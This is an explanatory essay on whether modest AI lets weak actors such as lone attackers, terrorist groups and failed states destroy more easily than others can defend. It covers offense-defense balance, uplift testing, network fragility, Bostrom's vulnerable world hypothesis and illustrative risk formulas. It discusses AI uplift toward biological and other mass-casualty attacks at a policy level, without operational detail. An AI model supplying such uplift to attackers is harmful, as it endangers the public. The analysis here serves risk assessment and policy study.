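# Modest AI in the hands of weak actors: is destruction easier than creation?

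## The claim, the actors and the terms

The asymmetry claim is that a given amount of skill, money or intelligence achieves more when used to destroy things than to build or protect them. If the claim is right, a terrorist group, a lone attacker or a poor government could do great harm with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that the leading companies surpassed a year ago, and defenders with better systems might still fail to stop them. The claim is older than today's AI, and people who make it can mean any of three things.

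### Physical, economic and strategic versions

The physical version of the claim is that there are more ways to break something like a bridge, a power grid or a living body than to make it. Such a thing works only while its many parts stay in a particular arrangement, and most changes to that arrangement make it work worse or stop it working. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2016), in *Review of Richard Rhodes’s The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, wrote of a "strong asymmetry" in the laws of physics between creating and destroying, with nuclear weapons as the leading case.

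In the same passage, Karpathy turned to the economic version, in which breaking a thing costs less than making or guarding it. Karpathy wrote that technology keeps raising the possible "destructive damage per person per dollar". The remark comes from a short book review and has no data behind it, but one could try to measure this quantity.

The economic version of the claim mixes two comparisons: the cost of destroying something against the cost of creating it, and the cost of attacking it against the cost of protecting it. A match costs far less than the barn it burns, but the farmer may still be able to afford a watchman. Researchers usually discuss the price of protection under the name offense-defense balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. They use the term loosely, and *The Impact of AI on the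 Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other senses, including the extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion, and difficulty. The easiest sense to measure is how much an attacker must spend to do a given harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Which side has the advantage on that measure varies by field. Good encryption costs almost nothing to use, but breaking it would cost an eavesdropper more than any government can pay. Missiles probably favor the attacker, according to a 2019 review by Garfinkel and Dafoe cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), though the review found wide variation across military scenarios.

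In the strategic version of the claim, the attacker has the advantage because it chooses the time and the target, while the defender has to be ready everywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this to software, where an adversary needs only one overlooked vulnerability, so defenders must find and patch them all. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than building a comprehensive defense.

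One version of the claim can hold where another fails. Banknotes in a vault burn as easily as any paper, but most thieves can't afford to reach them. Cheap AI does not by itself favor destruction. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, an early paper on AI and armed groups, points out that advances in AI lower the barrier to both constructive and destructive uses. The asymmetry claim holds only if destructive uses gain more from the same help or protective uses arrive too late.

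### Weak actors

A weak actor is an individual, a small group, or a small or failing state with little money, skill or industry compared with a major power. Much of the literature uses the term "non-state actors" instead. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, applies it to individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organizations and other malicious groups, which leaves out small and failing states.

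| Actor | Money and skill | Territory | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person | Own savings and own abilities | None; lives under some state's police | Severe if caught, but no threat to someone ready to die |
| Organized group | Donations, crime, sometimes a state sponsor; a few specialists | Sometimes a safe haven | Leaders, members and supporters are all within reach |
| Small state | Taxes, an army, perhaps laboratories | Borders that it controls | High: a fixed address for sanctions and retaliation |
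| Failed state | Government has little; armed factions fund themselves | Large areas outside government control | Low: no authority to deter, and few police to catch anyone |

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that punishment matters because it restrains actors who already have the means to do harm. Their 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They write that state sponsors of terrorism prefer deniable and measured actions, and have reason to hesitate before giving a client group advanced AI that it might use in ways the sponsor does not want. Terrorist groups fear failure, which can expose their networks and drive away supporters. Even the Islamic State had constituents whom it did not want to kill in large numbers. Byman and Subrahmanian see a bigger danger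 of mass killing in cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no constituents. If they are right, some of the actors with the fewest resources are also the hardest to deter.

A small state can be strong in particular fields, as North Korea is in nuclear weapons and hacking. A failed state seldom acts as a single attacker. Armed groups operate from its territory, and its own people are often the victims. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that in some places where law enforcement is weak, even a fairly small group with AI could cause disproportionate disruption.

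### Low-capability AI

Low-capability AI is AI that is well behind frontier models or narrow in function, and that a weak actor can use cheaply or run without help. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date.

A free chatbot is the most familiar example. It runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can apply safeguards: trained refusals, filters, and account checks. Chan points out that a few hundred dollars buys access to frontier models too, so safeguards, rather than price, are the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to use a hosted model.

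An open-weight model removes that control. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot monitor or stop its use. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face on May 26, 2026, all free to download. The best of these models are close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on a common index and found that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

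Models of that size need more than a home computer. The research group Epoch AI published a better guide for modest hardware in August 2025. It calculated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

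The third example is drone guidance software, which does a few trained tasks, such as recognizing a target or holding a course toward it when the radio link fails. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine priced one such module at $50 to $100. Breaking Defense (2025), citing a study by Kateryna Bondar, reported that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own frontline data and put them on drones. According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that still rely on a human operator for general guidance, for instance to identify a target. A small group would also lack Ukraine's army, engineers and large supply of combat footage for retraining.

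"Low-capability" is a relative term, and the level it refers to rises every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running AI benchmarks, found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $1 to $4 in two years. Later Epoch AI research, summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that these prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

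An attacker who waits can get an older frontier model very cheaply. By then defenders have something better, but whether their lead protects anyone depends on the harm. When email filters compete with fake emails, the better system has a good chance of winning. Other harms need only a fixed level of ability, so a lead may only give defenders more time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a toxic agent developed with a weak protein model, for which even a very capable model may not easily find a cure. Brian Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that terrorists can often make do with weaker open models because they tolerate imprecision that would trouble an army. Fishman formerly led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, an interest the article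 discloses.

### The steps of an attack

An AI model's abilities do no harm until somebody decides to use them, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out in discussing how to design experiments. To cause harm, an attacker needs intent, know-how, materials, the ability to carry out the plan, and enough secrecy to avoid arrest until it is done. AI affects each of these, but to very different degrees.

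AI may affect intent. Byman and Subrahmanian describe chatbots that could act as a recruiter or mentor, validating a lonely person's grievances for months. They add that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

AI should have its largest effect on know-how, which is also where the disagreement is sharpest. Some know-how can be written down, but the rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that instructions do not fully convey, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, fears that a model could coach an average person through a long technical process and fix mistakes along the way, much as a support line does. Byman and Subrahmanian agree that models are getting better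 at troubleshooting laboratory work, but still count tacit knowledge among the major constraints on biological terrorism.

Amodei further argues that very few people today have both the ability and the desire to cause a plague. The people able to do it are mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, while those who want mass death mostly lack the discipline and skill. If AI supplies the skill, the rarity of this combination will no longer protect people.

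AI cannot provide physical materials, but it can suggest suppliers and help raise money through fraud. Byman and Subrahmanian expect fraud to be its main contribution to terrorist finance. The lack of materials is less of an obstacle to hacking, which needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and software can do much of the work from beginning to end.

Carrying out a physical attack takes nerve and practice. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot's advice does not fix. Drone software is different because it carries out part of the attack. AI may help an attacker hide, but the operator of a hosted chatbot may notice the attacker's plans, and police use AI to search purchases, travel and messages for warning signs.

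Suppose an attacker has an even chance at each of the five steps, and the chances are independent. The whole plan then succeeds about 3 times in 100. If AI makes the know-how certain, the figure doubles to about 6 in 100, and the other four steps still stop most attempts. This is also a reply to the strategic version of the asymmetry claim, because the defender may need only one weak point in the attacker's plan. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Doubling one person's tiny chance leaves it tiny, but if thousands of people try, the chance that at least one succeeds might not be tiny.

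### Uplift

Uplift is the extra ability AI gives a person beyond what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot that correctly explains a page of a library textbook gives a would-be attacker almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. Developers use this comparison in their own safety policies. One policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes sets its threshold at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Researchers are to measure this by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. The group without the model often has ordinary internet access, as in some of the trials that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*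 (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Organizations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, that the UK AI Safety Institute reserves the term "uplift studies" for studies of harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the difference between one model version and the next. Their uplift figures may therefore not be comparable.

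Choosing the baseline also gets harder as AI spreads, because someone with last year's open-weight model at home already has more than a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes capability thresholds that do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI. The choice can change a test's conclusion. If four successive models each improve a person's chances by a fifth, together they roughly double them, but a test of any one model against its predecessor would show only a modest gain.

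### Ordinary and catastrophic attacks

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian. An ordinary attack of this kind kills a few people, sometimes dozens, while a catastrophic attack would kill many thousands or millions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also concerns harm of this severity. AI could make ordinary attacks more frequent without making catastrophic ones more likely, or the reverse.

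Writers on terrorism tend to expect AI to help with ordinary attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian foresee a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers, and Fishman expects targeted attacks with AI-guided weapons within a few years. Amodei worries most about biology, where a motive that almost nobody has "only has to materialize once". But he grants that the best objection is the gap between what attackers could do and what they actually try. They may not want to do months of patient work with a fair chance of infecting themselves.

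The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. A hundred attacks a year, each killing ten people, cause a thousand deaths annually, and a rise in their number would soon show up in the records. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has the same average toll, but there is about a 95 percent chance that fifty years of records would contain no such attack.

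## Arguments that destroying is easier than building

The physical argument for the asymmetry rests on counting arrangements. Twenty numbered volumes can stand on a shelf in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and only one is correct. Swapping any two volumes spoils the correct order, but a random swap on a jumbled shelf almost never restores it. A power grid or a human body has far more parts, and although more than one arrangement of them works, the working ones are a tiny share of the total.

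Karpathy supported the physical version of the argument with a short history of weapons. For thousands of years people could destroy only with spears, arrows and fire. Chemical explosives arrived about 120 years before his 2016 review, followed by atomic weapons, which he called more than 100 million times as efficient. But that history is about energy, and people can use concentrated energy in power stations as well as in bombs.

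The argument from counting arrangements also leaves out scale. Jumbling every encyclopedia in a country would require visiting every shelf. To do great harm with little effort, an attacker needs either something that spreads by itself, such as fire, infection or a computer worm, or a single target that a great many people depend on.

### Single points of failure

Probability also supports the claim, because a complicated project often needs every step to work, so a single failure can ruin it. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable. If the steps are independent and nobody can repeat a failed one, the project succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

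An attacker seems to have the advantage when the loss of any one critical point brings a system down. Suppose a system has 20 such points and the attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of disabling each. The probability that all 20 hold is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the attacker has about a 64 percent chance of bringing the system down.

Suppose each point also has an independent backup, which the attacker again has a 5 percent chance of beating. The chance of beating both at any one point is then 0.25 percent, and the attacker's overall chance drops to about 5 percent. The attacker is as skilled as before, so the whole improvement comes from the design of the target. The backups do have to be independent. If half the attacks that beat a component also beat its backup, perhaps because both run the same software, the attacker succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

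Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), also found that the damage from an attack depends on a network's design. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one, every point had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most points had only a few links and a handful of hubs had a great many, as on the internet. Removing 5 percent of the points at random from the network with hubs did not change the average length of the shortest path between two points, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the evenly linked network, it made little difference which points they removed.

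A repeat of the test used a map of the internet at the time, which linked 6,209 separately run networks. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent of these networks more than tripled the path length, while removing 2.5 percent at random had no effect on it. To do the same damage, an attacker would have to knock out about 155 major networks at once, which is beyond most weak actors.

Designers can reduce this weakness. *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks* (2011) describes a way to rewire real networks to make them more robust to targeted attack without increasing the total length of the connections. The most robust designs resembled an onion, with the hubs at the core and rings of less and less connected points around them. Two points in the same ring could usually reach each other without going through a bigger hub. The rewiring was simulated, and moving actual power lines would cost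 much more.

Some kinds of complexity may be dangerous even without an attacker. *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) calls this the Fragile World Hypothesis.

### Attackers have to build too

Most arrangements of a weapon's parts do nothing, so the calculation for the 100-step project also applies to an attacker building a weapon. The table shows the chance of finishing one if every step has to work the first time.

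| Weapon project | Each step 95% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 90% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 37% |

A novice who gets each step right 95 percent of the time would almost never finish the long project but would finish the short one more often than not. This fits the heavy use of guns and bombs that Byman and Subrahmanian reported. It also suggests why people worry about AI advice. If the advice raised the success rate of every step from 95 to 99 percent, the novice would be about sixty times as likely to finish the long project. If it improved only half the steps, because the others depend on tacit knowledge, the chance of finishing would rise to about 5 percent.

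Second attempts help even more. If the same novice notices every failure and can repeat each failed step once, the chance of finishing the 100-step project rises from 0.6 percent to 78 percent. Troubleshooting, which Amodei fears AI will provide, could therefore help an attacker more than better instructions would. But repeating a step takes time and material, and each extra purchase or test increases the risk that an attacker in hiding will be discovered.

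Software attacks need fewer physical steps, but they still take organized work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the effects of releasing open-weight models, points out that using a model effectively also takes computing power, data, people and working routines.

The arguments from counting and probability show that breaking something with no guard, no backup and no means of repair usually takes fewer correct steps than making it. They do not show that weak actors will succeed, because that depends on how complex the weapon is and how well the target can withstand an attack.

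### Power to help and power to harm

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Technology keeps producing larger effects at lower cost, and people can use almost any of it to do harm. A knife that cuts broccoli easily also cuts flesh, and the fuel that lets a jet carry passengers long distances made the September 11 attacks possible. Huemer argues that if these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.

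The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", because people who learn to control a system well enough to improve it can often use the same control to make it worse. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann made the same argument in a 1955 essay that Nielsen (2024) quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs".

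The dual-use argument explains why the power to help and the power to harm grow together, but not why the power to harm should grow faster. Nielsen concedes in a footnote that he has no prior reason to expect deeper understanding to serve bad ends more than good ones, and he treats the matter as an empirical question about the universe.

Huemer therefore needs a further premise, that defense is "generally a losing game" because destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. His evidence is a Cold War story. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile shield, US defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would respond by building more missiles, since a missile cost less than the means of stopping it. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives another example, the American Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy spending.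 Both examples involve superpowers with large nuclear arsenals, so they are weak evidence about small groups.

In conventional war, by contrast, military strategists generally agree that a defender can win while spending less than the attacker, according to *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021). The usual explanation is that an invader has to maintain long supply lines and hold the land it takes. In the paper's mathematical model, the invader is also at a disadvantage because the harder it fights, the more it ruins the territory it hopes to win. The defender in this model is more than twice as likely to win even when attack and defense cost the same. But an attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to hold land and doesn't mind ruining it.

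In computer security, attackers and defenders each have advantages. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) concludes that AI's occasional errors hurt defenders more than attackers, because one missed intrusion may undo a whole defense. The same paper notes that large organizations have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers and can afford several layers of protection. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* counts defenders' resilience and greater numbers as advantages, and their bureaucracy and need for reliability as disadvantages.

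### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, cheap recipe that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. The idea is close to Bostrom's in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the next section discusses.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates the energy cost of a nuclear explosion to show that physics does not obviously rule out cheap recipes for mass destruction. A one-kiloton blast releases a little over 4 trillion joules. At a wholesale price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs on the order of $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, so energy accounts for almost none of that cost. The estimate does not show that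 anyone could build a cheap bomb, because no known process turns electricity into such an explosion, and the material that real bombs need is hard to make and under government control.

Nielsen also imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain coated in a thin, inert layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would have no experience of fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Once somebody learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, the sand could catch fire and the blaze could spread across the planet. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry works, the example shows that a world can be far more dangerous than its inhabitants suspect, but not how common such worlds are or whether Earth is one.

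One objection is that if catastrophe were so easy, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen answers that accidents explore very few of the possibilities. Someone trying a different order of twenty numbered volumes every second would need about 77 billion years to try them all, more than five times the age of the universe, but someone who can read the numbers on the spines can sort them in a minute. Similarly, billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands how matter works can search directly for the dangerous ones. Nielsen does not claim that this makes easy nuclear weapons likely. The same understanding would also help people search for defenses.

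Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to greatly speed up the search for recipes for ruin. A weak actor with low-capability AI is therefore unlikely to discover one. Weak actors would become dangerous once someone else had found one and let it spread, since such recipes are by definition easy to follow.

How destructive a technology is depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. A disease that devastates one population may not harm another that has immunity, and long-range missiles would be less of a threat if an effective shield had come first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against in any surroundings. His clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds self-replicating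 machines that consume their environment a more plausible candidate.

### Repair and the Friendly World Hypothesis

The bookshelf is a poor model of a living thing because it stays jumbled until somebody sorts it, while a living thing can heal itself. Disorder tends to grow in an isolated system, but organisms and societies take in energy from outside and use some of it for repairs. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, finds it surprising that the laws of physics allow stable systems that maintain themselves and tolerate faults. Because they do, immune systems, courts and armed forces can keep a small part of an indifferent universe fairly safe.

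Damage accumulates only if an attacker causes it faster than others can repair it. If a saboteur can disable one of a city's ten pumping stations each month, and engineers need a week to fix it, the city never has more than one out of service. Harm that multiplies by itself is more dangerous because it can grow faster than people can repair it. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this argument about engineered diseases, which could spread widely before anyone developed a cure.

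Fire also spreads by itself, and people have largely learned to live with it. Nielsen grants that starting a fire is much easier than guarding against one. Societies change the surroundings, through fire-resistant materials, building codes and early detection, rather than trying to make matches safe. He puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, or over $900 per resident. A match costs almost nothing, so the defender spends vastly more than an arsonist, but the country can afford it.

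Optimists also argue from history. Nielsen (2025) acknowledges in *ASI existential risk* that over the past four centuries, technology gave individuals much more power while violence between people gradually declined. A common explanation is that cooperation and institutions improved enough to outweigh the new dangers. Nielsen thinks the best skeptical reply is that societies deal with problems as they arise, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He expects this to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up over a longer period if AI greatly speeds up discovery.

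Nielsen named the optimistic position the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach a set of capabilities that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. This is a coherent rival to the vulnerable world hypothesis, but a world in which terrorists killed a million people every decade could still count as friendly, because civilization would survive.

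Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern technologies that nobody has invented. In 2023 Nielsen considered the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but by 2026 he thought it "very likely" that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin. He admits that this view is partly intuition. He suspects that the intuition depends on training, because physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce surprises such as chain reactions, while economists have less feel for what may remain undiscovered in the physical world.

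Nielsen now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and thinks the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizable share of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 bioengineering has plausibly made smaller actors capable of world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. Nielsen, who is not a biologist, does not estimate what resources they would need.

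## Models of attackers, defenders and numbers

The danger from weak actors depends on how many people could carry out a catastrophic attack and how many of them would want to. Bostrom combined these questions in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than by careful policy.

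Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have them. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and scientists elsewhere would have found the method anyway. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

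Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The default condition has three parts:

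- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

All three describe the world today, so Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing as a remedy. He also discusses great powers with a reason to strike first and the combined effect of millions of ordinary polluters, but "easy nukes" is the case that concerns weak actors.

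The more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, he expects civilization would fall within a few years. If anyone could make a bomb that destroys a city, no single attacker could bring down civilization, but hundreds acting independently might. Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

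### Counting attackers

A short formula shows how Bostrom's argument relies on large numbers. Suppose N people can attempt a catastrophic attack. Each has a chance p of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a chance q of succeeding. The chance that a particular person causes a catastrophe that year is pq, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − pq)^N, and the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − pq)^N.

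The table uses a p of one in a million and a q of 10 percent. Both are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| People able to try (N) | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 99% |

When the yearly risk is small, it is roughly N × p × q, so doubling any factor doubles the risk. AI could change all three. Good advice would raise N by bringing the attack within reach of more people, and troubleshooting would raise q. The doubling or tripling that Amodei reported applies to q, because it was in the likelihood of success. AI might raise p by encouraging people with grievances, or by making an attack seem feasible to someone who would otherwise have dismissed the idea. Defenders can use AI to detect plots earlier, which lowers q.

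N has the most room to grow, because q can never exceed 100 percent. But the people AI newly makes "able" would be less competent than those who were able before. Suppose AI raises N from a thousand to a million, and the newcomers succeed in only 1 attempt in 1,000. The yearly risk then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, far below the 9.5 percent in the table. Counting everyone with a chatbot as a capable attacker with an expert's success rate therefore greatly exaggerates the danger.

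The formula also leaves out imitation. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would occur to people everywhere, which would raise p. Governments would respond with measures that would lower q.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models how long a civilization survives, using one parameter for how deadly its biotechnology is and another for its psychology and society. With data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the model gave human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. For comparison, a constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a median of about 69 years. But a database of papers is a poor guide to how many people could make a civilization-ending weapon, and any error in that number directly affects the result.

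Some catastrophes could be accidents. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines that 500 people out of 10 billion have access to a "doomsday button", and that each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. Torres points out that making people kinder might not help, since there seems to be no link between moral character and avoiding mistakes.

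### Are the able also willing?

The table uses the same p for every N, as if people who are able to attack were just as willing as everyone else. Torres argues that one cannot judge the danger from weapons alone, and compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has a weapon that could destroy the planet, but they are all peaceful. The second is more dangerous even though it has only one such weapon, because a quarter of the people can reach it and they are all psychopaths.

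Most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, according to Torres, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. North Korea's leaders, if they are rational, also need a world in which to hold power. Torres's candidates for the apocalyptic residual are much rarer:

- believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved;
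- radical environmentalists who see human extinction as the way to save other life;
- people who, like some school shooters, want to kill as many others as possible before dying;
- some negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering and might conclude that nobody should be left to suffer.

Even these people would not all want the same weapon. A person who wants to end all suffering needs one that kills everybody, while an anarchist who only wants industrial society to collapse does not. So p depends on the kind of attack, and a figure for mass shootings is little help in estimating p for pandemics.

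*Existential Terrorism*, a paper in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, found that several violent groups had shown an interest in threatening humanity's survival, but that their ambitions vastly exceeded their capabilities. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought a device for making earthquakes.

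This record is only weak evidence that ability and willingness exclude each other, because it would look much the same if the two traits were unrelated. In that case, if a thousand people are able and one person in a million is willing, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that anybody is both.

The relationship between ability and willingness matters a great deal for AI, however. Suppose today's thousand able people are scientists, and only one in 100 million of them would try in a given year, because training and careers filter out the rest. With a q of 10 percent, the yearly risk is one in a million. If AI gives the same ability to a million ordinary people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the risk rises to 9.5 percent. That is nearly a hundred thousand times as high, because N has grown a thousandfold and p a hundredfold. Even if only 1 in 1,000 of these people's attempts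 succeeded, the risk would be about a thousand times what it was. This example puts numbers on Amodei's argument about skill and motive, which is a stronger reason for concern than the growth of N alone. The relationship could also run the other way, since a person set on mass killing may study for years to become able. In that case the able are already more willing than average, and AI would add less risk.

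The size of the apocalyptic residual can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković criticizes treating it as a fixed list of people and suggests that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of those in it. If so, a government that expanded surveillance to catch such people might create more of them. This is a hypothesis, since the paper's main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković also objects to modeling invention as random draws from an urn. Each technology builds on neighboring ones, so researchers could try to map the dangerous areas before anyone reaches them.

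In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) qualifies the earlier focus on people who want destruction and recommends combining it with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. *Who shapes global risk?*, a 2026 review of this literature, observes that very few groups usually have the power to influence such events.

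### How the balance changes with scale

The chance q that an attempt succeeds depends on the defender as well as the attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes this with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for every combination of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D. One measure of the offense-defense balance is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, so a higher figure means that attacking is easier. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to reach that level, the balance is one-third.

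Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio of attacker's to defender's spending needed for a successful attack can change as both sides spend more, although writers often quote a single ratio for a whole type of conflict. An attacker who needs $3 million to beat $1 million does not necessarily need $6 million to beat $2 million. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an invader can go around it, but doubling its length closes the border. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost.

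They apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, and defenders look for the same flaws to fix them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has an independent chance p of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). When p is 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws on average and the defender has found 1 of those, which leaves 9. The number of usable flaws rises to 25 when p is 0.5 and falls back to 9 when p is 0.9.

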